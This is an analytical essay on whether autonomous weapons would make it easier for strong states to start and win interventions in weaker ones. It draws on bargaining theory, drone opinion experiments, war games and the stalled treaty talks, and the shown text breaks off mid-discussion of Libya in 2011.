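# Would autonomous weapons make it easier to win interventions in weaker states?

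## What is the claim, and what would count as winning?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that they will lead rich countries to invade poor ones more often, because the invader will lose machines instead of soldiers. He made the argument to Katie Couric in August 2025, in *The “Godfather of AI,” Dr. Geoffrey Hinton, on AI’s Existential Risk*, an episode of the podcast Next Question with Katie Couric. Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier* quotes him as saying that "their citizens coming back in body bags" is what stops rich countries from invading. If they send autonomous weapons, Hinton said, "you'll get dead robots coming back".

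Hinton had given a fuller version two months earlier, in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. He argued that powerful countries have always been able to invade small ones, but when their soldiers die, relatives object and protest builds at home, as it did over Vietnam. Dead robots would cause much less protest, and arms makers would welcome the losses because each robot is expensive to replace. So big countries will invade small ones "more often". When Bartlett suggested that the danger lay in robots malfunctioning, Hinton replied that the problem arises even if they do exactly what their builders want and are no smarter than people.

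Hinton's argument is about domestic politics. He assumes that the strong state could already beat the weak one, and holds that only the prospect of dead soldiers restrains it. That is a strong premise, because money, allies, fear of retaliation and the lack of anything worth taking also deter states from intervening. If casualties are one restraint among several, removing them changes less. Vietnam is also an awkward example, because the prospect of casualties did not keep the United States out, and the protest grew after years of fighting. The case illustrates how casualties might end a war, though whether they do is a separate dispute. It does not show that they prevent one.

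Hinton has since become less sure about what to do. In June 2026 he told NBC News that the question was "more complicated than I used to think" because "Ukraine is surviving because of drones", according to Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026). This bears on the body-bag argument as well as the case for a ban. Hinton originally pictured robots on only one side, but in this war the weaker state, Ukraine, is using drones to kill the invader's soldiers.

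### Who else makes the argument

Campaigners made this argument years earlier. The Nation's *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, written after a round of UN talks in August 2018, makes the same point about body bags. It adds that if no soldiers come home dead, the public may stop noticing what its government does abroad, and the government will find it easier to sell a story of victory. On this view, remote and autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force most when the other side has no equivalent weapons, and they shift the risk of war onto the people of the weaker country.

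Among researchers, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the most careful statement of the claim in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They fear that each war will kill fewer people, but that there will be enough additional wars to raise the total number of deaths. They also expect the weaker side to adapt. A state or movement that can no longer inflict casualties on the battlefield may turn to terrorism and assassination, which can still reach the stronger state's people. They propose requiring a significant human presence in combat, which would in effect deliberately keep some soldiers at risk.

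Governments that want a treaty have tended to argue for it on other grounds, proposing rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. But states with less advanced militaries were among the early supporters of a ban, and the opponents in 2018 included the United States, Russia and Israel. We would expect this split if weak states feared invasion by robots, but also if states simply opposed limits on weapons they were good at making.

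The latest attempt to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons failed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at the end of a week-long review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts particular kinds of arms, and its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and midway through the week 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the final night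 from the perspective of those who wanted a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and objected to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by half past three in the morning. The United States had joined Russia in weakening earlier drafts. Israel also opposed a negotiating timetable before the conference opened, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

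### An early dissent

Not everyone accepts that robots make war more likely. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post for the effective altruism community by former artillery soldier Kyle Bogosian, responds to an August 2017 news story. It calls the body-bag argument "a little bit gross" because the argument relies on soldiers like Bogosian dying to restrain politicians. Taken literally, the argument would also count against body armour and medics.

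Bogosian's main objection is that machines cost money. If a government minds losing a machine as much as losing an equally capable soldier, using machines does not change its decision about going to war. If the machines are better than soldiers but more expensive, it may fight less to preserve them. Bogosian concedes that governments probably do respond disproportionately to the deaths of their own soldiers, and tries to work out how disproportionate the response must be for robots to increase total deaths. If civilians make up half of all war dead, governments would have to treat the difference between losing a human army and losing a comparable army of machines as more than a third of the total cost of war.

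A third is probably a high bar for a war of national survival. A government is most likely to clear it in an intervention, because a rich state fighting far from home has little else at stake. Bogosian similarly expects robots to have a worse effect in "wars of foreign intervention and peacekeeping" than in wars of national security. The humanitarian saving is also smaller in interventions, because the weaker state's soldiers still die if only the intervener has robots.

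Bogosian's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a vehicle a soldier steers from a safe distance protects that soldier just as well as one that steers and shoots by itself. If the worry is that countries will go to war more easily when fewer of their own soldiers die, a ban on autonomy alone would leave most of that worry in place.

### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

Whether a weapon is autonomous or remotely operated depends on who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it detects and destroys radars whose precise positions nobody knew at launch, and can return to base if it finds none. The American Reaper is remotely operated. Its crew sit at a ground station, sometimes thousands of miles away, where they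 watch the video feed, choose targets and decide when to fire.

Read broadly, the definition of an autonomous weapon includes some very old devices. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine goes off when someone steps on it, without anyone making a decision at that moment. The line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons is also shifting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop", which once implied hands-on remote control, increasingly means a person who presses a button with little insight into what the system is doing.

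Most of the evidence about machines in interventions comes from remotely operated weapons, because armies have used them far more. The United States has fired missiles from remotely piloted aircraft since 2001. For a long time, autonomous weapons did narrow jobs such as hunting radars. Newer ones can pursue vehicles and people, and Turkey's Kargu-2 has appeared on battlefields in Libya, but governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous mode in combat. In November 2026, activists cited by ABC News described autonomous strikes in a few conflict zones but no widespread rollout. Even in Ukraine, people pilot and direct most of the drones, according to Business Insider.

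The drone record is quite a good guide to how autonomous weapons would affect the intervener's casualties. Both kinds of weapon keep its soldiers out of the line of fire, so if Hinton is right that soldiers' deaths provoke protest, two decades of drone use should already show some of the effect of reducing them. The record is a poor guide to what autonomous weapons could do in large numbers. A remotely operated weapon needs a trained operator and a radio link, so an army can field only as many as it has crews for, and an enemy can jam the link. Autonomy loosens both limits, so a state might one day send far more machines than any drone force has had, and the drone record contains little about what such a force could do on a city street.

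### Stages and aims

An intervention, as the word is used here, is the use of armed force by one state inside a weaker one, from a single raid to a full occupation. The stronger state is the intervener. A large intervention has four stages:

1. **Decision.** Leaders choose to use force, and persuade or ignore their parliament, public and allies.
2. **Defeat of the army.** The intervener destroys or scatters the weaker state's organised forces.
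3. **Control of territory.** It holds towns and roads, and keeps enough order for some authority to govern.
4. **Political settlement.** The people who matter locally accept, or at least stop fighting, the arrangement that the intervener wants to leave behind.

An insurgency usually begins in the third stage. It is a long armed struggle in which a non-state group avoids open battle and seeks support among the population. Counterinsurgency is a government's or occupier's effort to defeat it. An insurgent group can succeed without beating the intervener's army if it survives and makes sure that no settlement holds without it.

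Few interventions go through all four stages, because interveners want very different things.

| Aim | What the intervener wants | Example | What it has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | To kill or seize someone, or destroy something, and leave | US killing of Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, 2011 | Getting in and out |
| Punishment | To make a government pay for something it did | US missile strike on a Syrian air base, 2017 | Damage that the government feels |
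| Policy change | To make a government act differently while it stays in power | NATO bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, 1999 | A concession that lasts |
| Change of government | To replace the rulers | US-led invasion of Iraq, 2003 | All four stages |
| Annexation | To keep the territory | Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, 1990 | All four stages, with control that never ends |

Winning means achieving the political result the intervener set out to get, and having it last. We can judge a raid within hours, but judging a change of government may take decades, and the aim often changes in the meantime. Leaders can then claim success by quietly choosing an easier aim. The fairest test is to compare the country some years after the troops leave with the aims stated at the start and any larger ones adopted along the way.

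Afghanistan shows why battles are a poor measure of success. The United States and its allies attacked in October 2001, after the Taliban government refused to hand over the al-Qaeda leaders behind the attacks of 11 September, and by early December the Taliban had lost Kabul and Kandahar. They regrouped as an insurgency, but for most of the next twenty years they could not hold a major city against American air power, and American forces won nearly every large engagement. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul while the last American troops were still at the airport. The intervention had achieved a good deal within ten weeks as a punishment for sheltering al-Qaeda, but it failed completely as a change of government. People have long confused these two aims, and new technology encourages the confusion. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that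 new military capabilities have always encouraged illusions of control over war and "flawed theories of success".

### Three claims in one

"Autonomous weapons would make it easier to win interventions" runs together three statements that need different evidence.

- **Easier to start.** Leaders with autonomous weapons will use force against weaker states in cases where, with soldiers at risk, they would have held back. The evidence to look for is in how often states use force, and in how voters and officials react when no soldiers are in danger.
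- **Easier to fight.** The intervener will defeat the enemy's forces and hold ground at a lower cost in lives, money and time. Here the evidence lies in battles and occupations, and in how well machines have replaced soldiers in them so far.
- **Easier to bring to the intended political result.** More interventions will end with the concession, government or border that the intervener wanted. Only the outcomes of whole wars can show this.

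Hinton asserts that interventions will be easier to start, and supports this with the body-bag argument. He also calls the weapons a big advantage to an invader, which implies that the fighting will be easier too. He doesn't address the political result, and the body-bag argument is relevant to it only if interveners fail mainly because their own losses make them withdraw.

One of these statements can be true while another is false. If autonomous weapons made interventions much easier to start but no easier to settle, strong states would fight more wars and stay in them longer, and the number of failures would rise with the number of wars. The success rate could fall even if the weapons helped in every war, because leaders might also start harder wars that they would otherwise have avoided.

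## How would cheaper war change which wars are fought?

Suppose a strong state intervenes only when it expects the gain to exceed the cost. If p is its chance of success, V is what success is worth to it, and c is what the war will cost it in lives, money and trouble, it intervenes when p × V is greater than c. If success is worth 100 and the war costs 60, the state needs a better than 60% chance of winning. If the cost falls to 20, it needs only a better than 20% chance.

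Suppose this state has 100 opportunities to intervene, each worth 100 if it wins, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If each war costs 60, the state fights the 40 it is most likely to win. Its chance of success in those averages 80%, so it wins 32 and loses 8. If machines take over the dangerous work and lower the cost to 20, the state fights 80 wars with an average chance of success of 60%, winning 48 and losing 32.

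The state wins 16 more wars than before, but its success rate drops from 80% to 60% even though no war became harder. The 40 wars it would have fought anyway turn out the same. It also fights 40 wars it used to pass up, with chances of success between 20% and 60%, and wins only 16 of them. The average result changes because the state fights a different set of wars, which is a selection effect.

Autonomous weapons would presumably help the state win as well. If they add 0.1 to every chance of success, up to a maximum of 1, the state now fights 90 wars, winning 58 and losing 32.

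| Cost of war | Gain in chance of success | Wars fought | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.1 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| 20 | none | 80 | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 90 | 58 | 32 | 64% |

Better weapons at the old cost would raise the success rate a little, but cheaper war lowers it by much more. At a cost of 20, the weapons would have to add about 0.37 to the chance of winning each war for the state to win 80% of its wars again, and by then it would be intervening at all 100 opportunities. From the top row to the bottom one, victories rise by 26 and defeats quadruple.

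The state's own net gain (its winnings minus its costs) rises from 800 to 4,000, but the weaker states suffer 90 interventions instead of 40.

### What the numbers depend on

The success rate falls mainly because chances of success are spread evenly, so many opportunities lie between 20% and 60%, where a cheap war is worth trying and an expensive one is not. A great power's chance of success in a raid is usually close to 100%, so cheaper raids would mean more raids but hardly any more failures. Attempts to change a government are much less certain to succeed, so we should expect a strong selection effect there.

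The example also assumes that every success is worth 100. A lower cost makes states willing to fight over small prizes as well as at poor odds. A state with a 95% chance of winning something worth 30 would refuse to fight at a cost of 60 but accept at a cost of 20. If most of the new wars were like that, the success rate would rise. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), expects aggressive states to fight many expensive wars that they win "for trivial stakes". His example is Britain's use of airpower in Somaliland in 1920, which crushed a rebellion and secured a protectorate that drained the Colonial Office's budget and did little for British security.

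Cutting the cost from 60 to 20 assumes that leaders count soldiers' deaths as two thirds of a war's cost, and that the machines are free. If deaths were only a quarter of the cost, removing them would lower it to 45. The state would then fight 55 wars and win about 40 of them, a much smaller change.

Leaders must also know their chances. Suppose they believe the machines have raised every chance of winning by 0.1 when they have made no difference. At a cost of 20 the state again fights 90 wars, but it wins only 49 or 50 of them. Overconfidence in a new weapon does more damage when war is cheap, because the cost does less to deter leaders from acting on their mistake.

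Finally, the weaker state in this example cannot make concessions, bluff or find allies, and allowing for these responses could change the result completely.

### What if the weaker state can give in?

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a founding work of the modern theory of war, starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand to the outcome that fighting would bring. An explanation of war has to show what prevents that agreement.

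Suppose a strong state, A, and a weak state, B, are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and war costs A cA and B cB, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Fighting is worth p − cA to A, so A will refuse any smaller share. Fighting is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B will accept any division that gives A less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer war to no division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. For example, if two people can either split $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance of taking it all, each should value the fight at $30, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

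Because these costs are relative to the stakes, cA equals c / V. The decision rule, p × V > c, is therefore equivalent to p − cA > 0. A meets this condition exactly when it would rather fight than get nothing, which is also when it can credibly threaten to fight.

Take an opportunity where A has a 60% chance of winning and fighting would cost B 20 out of 100. When war costs A 60, it is worth nothing to A, the range runs from 0 to 80, and B may get away with conceding nothing. When war costs A 20, the range runs from 40 to 80, and B must give up at least 40. If they split the difference, B's concession rises from 40 to 60. (If A can always make the final offer it takes 80 in both cases, so B's loss depends on its having had some bargaining power to begin with.)

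The range of deals both sides prefer to war has halved, but it would stay open even if war cost A nothing, as long as fighting still hurt B. So if both sides know the odds and each other's costs, making war cheaper for the strong side leads the weak side to accept worse terms without a fight. The 40 extra wars in the worked example would instead be 40 extra capitulations, which would not appear in a count of wars.

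### What if the strong state has to guess?

Wars occur again in another version of Fearon's model because A does not know how much B would mind fighting. A seizes a share, and B then decides whether to fight for it.

Keep the 60% chance, and suppose B's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 40, all equally likely. If A seizes 60, no B will fight, because fighting would on average recover only the 40 that B already has. If A takes more, the Bs that mind fighting least will resist. Fearon's formula tells A to take 60 plus half the amount by which its own cost falls short of 40:

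- At a cost of 60, A takes the safe 60 and there is no war.
- At a cost of 20, A takes 70 and runs a 25% risk of war.
- At no cost, A takes 80 and the risk is 50%.

Fearon proves that, in a broad class of cases, the risk of war is always above zero once the strong state's cost of fighting is small enough. The strong state has less reason to be careful, even though it is neither misinformed nor reckless.

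B cannot solve this by telling A how hard it would fight, because every B would claim to be ready to fight to the end, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning changed little. States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing the preparations its chances depended on. Autonomous weapons may make such misjudgments more common, because a rival can count tanks by satellite but cannot see how good the software is.

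Fearon's other cause of war is the commitment problem, in which two sides could strike a bargain but one would have reason to break it later. In 1939 Finland refused to hand the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. Cheaper war probably makes this problem worse, because a weak state has less reason to trust a strong neighbour's promise to leave it alone if the neighbour would lose almost nothing by attacking again.

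Cheaper war could also make other weak states more likely to join a victim's resistance, which could deny the attacker some of the easy victories it expected. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker with two possible victims, the second of which must guess whether it is next. If attacking is cheap, the first attack looks more like the start of a campaign, whereas a very costly attack suggests that the attacker had some special reason to choose the first victim. In the simplest version, where the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the bystander's estimated chance of being next is 25% at an attack cost of 0.6 and 67% at a cost of 0.2. A bystander that fears it is next is more likely to join the resistance. But the model assumes that the two victims can resist effectively together, which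 two small states facing a great power's robots might not be able to do.

Fearon's model treats each state as one person who bears the war's losses and enjoys its gains, a simplification that matters a good deal for autonomous weapons. Fearon sets aside leaders who order wars and leave others to bear the losses, but says such cases are very important in practice. Leaders also don't always learn as the model requires. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government facing a stubborn opponent concluded that its own chances of winning were lower than it had thought. The model also fits poorly with an intervention to replace a government. In principle the ruler could trade power for money and a safe exile, but could not enforce the deal after stepping down.

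### Does fighting by machine settle anything?

Erik Gartzke's *Blood and robots* (2019) uses Fearon's theory of why wars start to ask what happens once machines do the fighting. On this view, a war ends when both sides have learned enough from it to agree on terms. They need to learn who would win and how strong each side's resolve is, meaning how much it is willing to sacrifice for what is at stake.

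Gartzke borrows an example from *Star Trek*, in which two planets fight by computer simulation and the citizens listed as dead report to be killed. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not which had the better army. A war between robots shows whose machines are better but reveals little about either side's resolve, because neither is risking what it values most.

In an intervention only the strong side has the robots, and Gartzke's argument then runs as follows:

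1. Leaders who risk only machines do not need to build much political support first, so they use force more often and over less important things.
2. The weaker side cannot tell whether its enemy cares. By sending machines, the intervener has shown that it is sensitive to casualties, and it may have entered the war only because the war was cheap.
3. The weaker side therefore has reason to hold out. It will lose any open battle, so it avoids battle, and the war drags on.
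4. With no soldiers within reach, it looks for people to hurt elsewhere: the intervener's leaders, its allies and eventually its civilians. Gartzke's precedent is Mogadishu, where the deaths of 18 Americans in 1993 persuaded President Clinton to leave Somalia.

Gartzke expects conflict to become "more frequent, but less definitive". He also expects the stronger side to be tempted to kill civilians when destroying equipment fails to make the enemy comply. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War intending to bomb precisely, but ended up bombing cities after finding that their crews could rarely hit military targets.

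Gartzke also qualifies the claim that there will be more conflict. Some weaker states will see that they cannot win and will settle, as Fearon's model predicts. Meanwhile, the strong state will start using force in places it once thought too marginal to be worth a soldier's life. So automation "should relocate contests" more than it changes how many there are. War could still become more frequent if the new conflicts outnumber the settlements, but Gartzke gives no estimate of either. For the states involved, relocation would matter as much as an increase, because the new wars would be fought in poor and remote countries that nobody had previously thought worth invading.

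The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that enemies will doubt an intervener's resolve if it loses little by fighting. Such an intervener needs little resolve, because it can keep going indefinitely and its enemy knows it. In Fearon's terms, a low cA makes the threat to fight more believable. Gartzke could answer that only the threat to keep fighting with machines becomes believable, and that a movement that can hide from machines has no reason to fear more of the same. The argument therefore depends on how much harm the machines can do by themselves. If they can find and kill insurgents faster than the insurgents can recruit, doubts about the intervener's resolve matter little.

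Gartzke gives historical examples but no systematic test, and some of the examples are doubtful. He expects bloody wars, such as the Iran-Iraq War, to be decisive, and contrasts them with inconclusive high-technology wars. But the Iran-Iraq War killed hundreds of thousands of people over eight years and ended roughly at the border where it had started.

The argument also depends on what the intervener wants. Gartzke distinguishes coercion, in which the victim must choose to comply, from conquest, in which the winner takes what it wants. Resolve matters most for coercion, because a state that wanted only territory, and could hold it with machines, would not need to persuade anyone. Gartzke thinks that cheap automated patrols could make occupation common again, which would mean that some wars end decisively.

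### Who pays when machines fight?

Fearon left out leaders who do not bear the burdens of their wars. Caverley's *The Myth of Military Myopia* (2010) makes a similar argument about voters. The voter with the median income bears the burden of war in casualties and taxes, and would like someone else to bear both. Machines help with both, because they replace soldiers and the rich pay most of the taxes that buy them. In 2005 the richest fifth of Americans paid 69% of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9%, according to the paper.

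Bogosian objected to the body-bag argument on the grounds that machines cost money too, so a government that replaces soldiers with machines still pays for war. Caverley offers a reply, which is that machines may cost the country a great deal but cost the deciding voter little.

In the worked example, suppose each war costs the country 60 but feels like 20 to the average voter, who gets the full benefit of success. The government follows the voter and fights 80 wars, winning 48. The victories are worth 4,800 and the wars cost 4,800, so the country gains nothing overall. If the government had counted the full cost, it would have fought 40 wars and the country would have come out 800 ahead. Economists call this problem moral hazard. People take more risks when others bear the consequences, as when drivers with theft insurance are more willing to park on the street.

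Moral hazard also affects how the wars are fought. Suppose that putting many soldiers among the population would give a 70% chance of success and cost the average voter 50, while bombing and shelling would give a 50% chance and cost them 15. If success is worth 100 to the voter, they expect to come out 20 ahead with soldiers and 35 ahead with firepower, so they rationally prefer firepower even though it is more likely to fail.

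Caverley finds this pattern in Vietnam. When the United States escalated in 1965, 64% of Americans in a Gallup poll supported greater involvement, but only 29% thought victory likely. That June, about 80% doubted or were unsure that airpower alone could stop North Vietnam from sending forces south, yet 58% wanted the bombing to continue. Caverley argues that President Johnson's advisers knew a strategy built on securing villages would work better, but rejected it because of the burden it would put on the average voter. The pattern recurred in Iraq, where the coalition's personnel rose by 28% during the "surge" and its air-dropped munitions by 746%, as Caverley noted in a 2016 debate about the book.

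Some of Caverley's broader statistics fit the theory but don't prove it. The share of new military interventions involving democracies rose from under 15% in 1960–1989 to 43% in 2000–2009, but the number of democracies also grew, and the Soviet Union was no longer there to deter them. Democracies won 62% of large wars between states, compared with 40% for non-democracies, but only 47% of their campaigns against insurgents abroad, compared with 58%. They may do worse against insurgents because they fight badly or because they choose harder wars, which is the selection effect. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that democracy itself makes little difference to the outcome after accounting for democracies' habit of fighting wars of choice abroad with machine-heavy armies. Caverley replies that this habit needs explaining. Even so, the formal model in *Democratic Militarism* has no simple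 link between machine-heavy forces and winning or losing.

Caverley gave the Iraq figures in a review forum on his book, Lake, Coyne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016). David Lake pointed out that the underlying theory, in which middle-income voters use government spending to take from the rich, has done poorly in tests on other kinds of policy. He also suspected that autocracies are worse, since a dictator can send the poor to fight and keep the gains. Christopher Coyne added that arms companies have their own influence. Northrop Grumman, for example, kept one version of its Global Hawk drone in production after people in the Air Force had suggested dropping it. Pascal Vennesson thought the historical cases were one-sided, and Caverley readily agreed, saying he had included them to show what the theory could explain.

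Elizabeth Saunders raised the most damaging objection, that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and take their opinions from political leaders. A poll may therefore show support for bombing only because the president had argued for it. Caverley's book distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the strong version, voters who are safe from the costs of war push their leaders towards it, while in the weak one they stop objecting and leaders do as they like. Caverley favours the strong version but allows that the weak one may be more plausible. Saunders thinks the weak one is more plausible, and that the two differ more than Caverley admits.

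Hinton's argument requires only that voters stop objecting to war, since he says that protest restrains leaders and that dead robots would not cause much of it. But Caverley concedes that this should make democracies' behaviour more variable, not necessarily more warlike. A cautious president would still avoid intervening, while an aggressive one would meet less resistance.

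## Have drones made states readier to use force?

Armed drones are the closest existing test of the claim that leaders start more wars when their own soldiers are safe, and opinion polls appear to support it. In June 2014, just after Islamic State militants overran much of northern Iraq, 56% of Americans favoured attacking them with drones and 43% favoured using crewed aircraft. That September, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq and 39% favoured sending ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that such polls cannot show why people prefer drones. Respondents might want to spare pilots, think drones more accurate, or take "ground troops" to mean another long war.

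### Survey experiments

An experiment can separate these reasons by changing one detail at a time. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and had one of four aims: killing terrorists, stopping Yemen from threatening oil shipments, halting mass killings, or saving a friendly government from rebels. About 300 people read each version. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

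Participants supported drones more than ground troops for every aim, but the gap was small, about the same size as the gap between men and women. Average answers stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove" whatever the weapon. Support also depended on the aim and was highest for attacks on terrorists. For halting mass killings, participants preferred crewed aircraft to drones, which Walsh and Schulzke could not explain. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes drones will make governments more willing to stop atrocities abroad.

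For the 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke repeated the counterterrorism version of the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and another 1,202 recruited online. In the representative sample, the odds that someone would give the attack their strongest support were 28% lower for ground troops than for drones. If half of participants gave a drone strike their strongest support, for example, about 42% would give it to the same attack by troops. Participants expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but about the same chance of success and risk to civilians, so concern for soldiers is the most likely reason for the gap.

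Drones and crewed aircraft received about the same support. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans see all air war as safe because enemies have shot down so few U.S. pilots in recent decades. If so, most of the political benefit of sparing soldiers came with command of the air, well before drones arrived. Autonomous weapons would then make the most difference where they replaced troops on the ground.

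Another of the book's experiments varied whether a peaceful solution was available. Drones did not make people more willing to attack when they had an alternative. This is some evidence against the strong version of Caverley's theory, in which voters push for war, but it is compatible with the weak version, in which they only stop objecting.

The small preference for drones over troops may come from what readers infer about the conflict. Readers told that the government has chosen drones may conclude that the place is too dangerous for soldiers, and so judge a different war from readers told that it has chosen troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments in which the weather determined whether drones or troops were used, so readers could infer nothing about the conflict from the choice. Support no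 longer differed. In real politics leaders do choose the weapon, and voters will draw conclusions from it. But if those conclusions produce the extra support, a president could not count on the same support for sending robots on a mission that looks like an invasion.

In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, as Americans do. Telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference.

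These experiments all varied the danger to the attacker's personnel, but none varied whether a person or a machine picked the target. Walsh and Schulzke expected autonomy to change little, because a drone's pilot is already out of danger. Autonomy might even reduce support. In a 2020–2021 survey of 28 countries that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, about 61% of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons, and India was the only country where a majority supported them. But people who oppose these weapons in principle may object less when the alternative is sending troops.

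A shift of a few points in public opinion could tip a closely divided country towards war, but Walsh and Schulzke doubt that it would make wars much more common. Their participants were reacting to a proposal, before anyone had died, so the survey cannot measure protest as bodies come home, which is what Hinton's argument is about.

### When someone shoots down a drone

Drones may also change what happens after an operation goes wrong. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team played American planners and had half an hour to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries. Dakastan, an American ally, was in a territorial dispute with neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreck had fallen in Katunia.

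Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

| Recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force only | 4 | 0 |
| Forces to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

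The drone teams responded to the attack, and most worried that doing nothing would look weak. One moved later flights further from the border, and another prepared a complaint to the United Nations with a threat of sanctions. But they joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The players who had lost a crew talked about duty to the dead, and one Army colonel announced, "The gloves are off." Their teams still tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile site, and another picked aircraft hangars, hoping to kill few people.

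Seven teams is a very small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there was a one in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three with a dead crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. A bigger limitation than the number of teams is that officers do not face voters, and nobody in an invented crisis suffers the consequences of a bad decision.

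Real incidents fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and President Trump, who remarked that nobody had been in it, responded with a cyberattack. The comparison is imperfect, since the two 2015 cases differed in more than the Russian pilot's death.

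Lin-Greenberg argues in the dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019) that drones lead states to launch missions more often, because the political risk is lower, but make each mission less likely to grow into a larger war. Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones can calm a crisis by giving each side better information about the other. The dissertation tests the theory with surveys, war games and the history of American and Israeli drone operations. Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), adds that a government may see a drone attack as less of an insult than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so respond less forcefully.

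If a great power can lose a drone over a weaker state without feeling bound to avenge it, the loss is less likely to lead to an invasion, but the great power is more likely to send drones in the first place. Shooting them down also becomes more tempting. In a second war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. A state that keeps losing drones may still retaliate hard eventually, especially if it has few of them. An intervener that had sent thousands of machines to hold a city would also have far more at stake than one drone, and the war games didn't cover that situation.

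Gartzke similarly predicts more frequent but less decisive conflict, but expects conflicts to drag on, while Lin-Greenberg expects them to stay small. Both could be right about different opponents. Katunia was a state whose government wanted to avoid a war with the United States, whereas an insurgent movement may see a long war as its best chance.

### Risk to soldiers in American law

Lower risk can free leaders from legal limits even if voters' views don't change. The 1973 War Powers Resolution requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities", a term it does not define, to report to Congress within 48 hours. After 60 days the president must end the forces' involvement unless Congress has authorised it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely.

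In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to protect civilians from the forces of its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When that limit expired on 20 May, American aircraft and drones were still in action, and President Obama neither stopped them nor obtained authorisation. In a report to Congress on 15 June, the administration argued that the operations were not hostilities because they did not involve "sustained fighting or active exchanges of fire with hostile forces", ground troops or a serious threat of American casualties.

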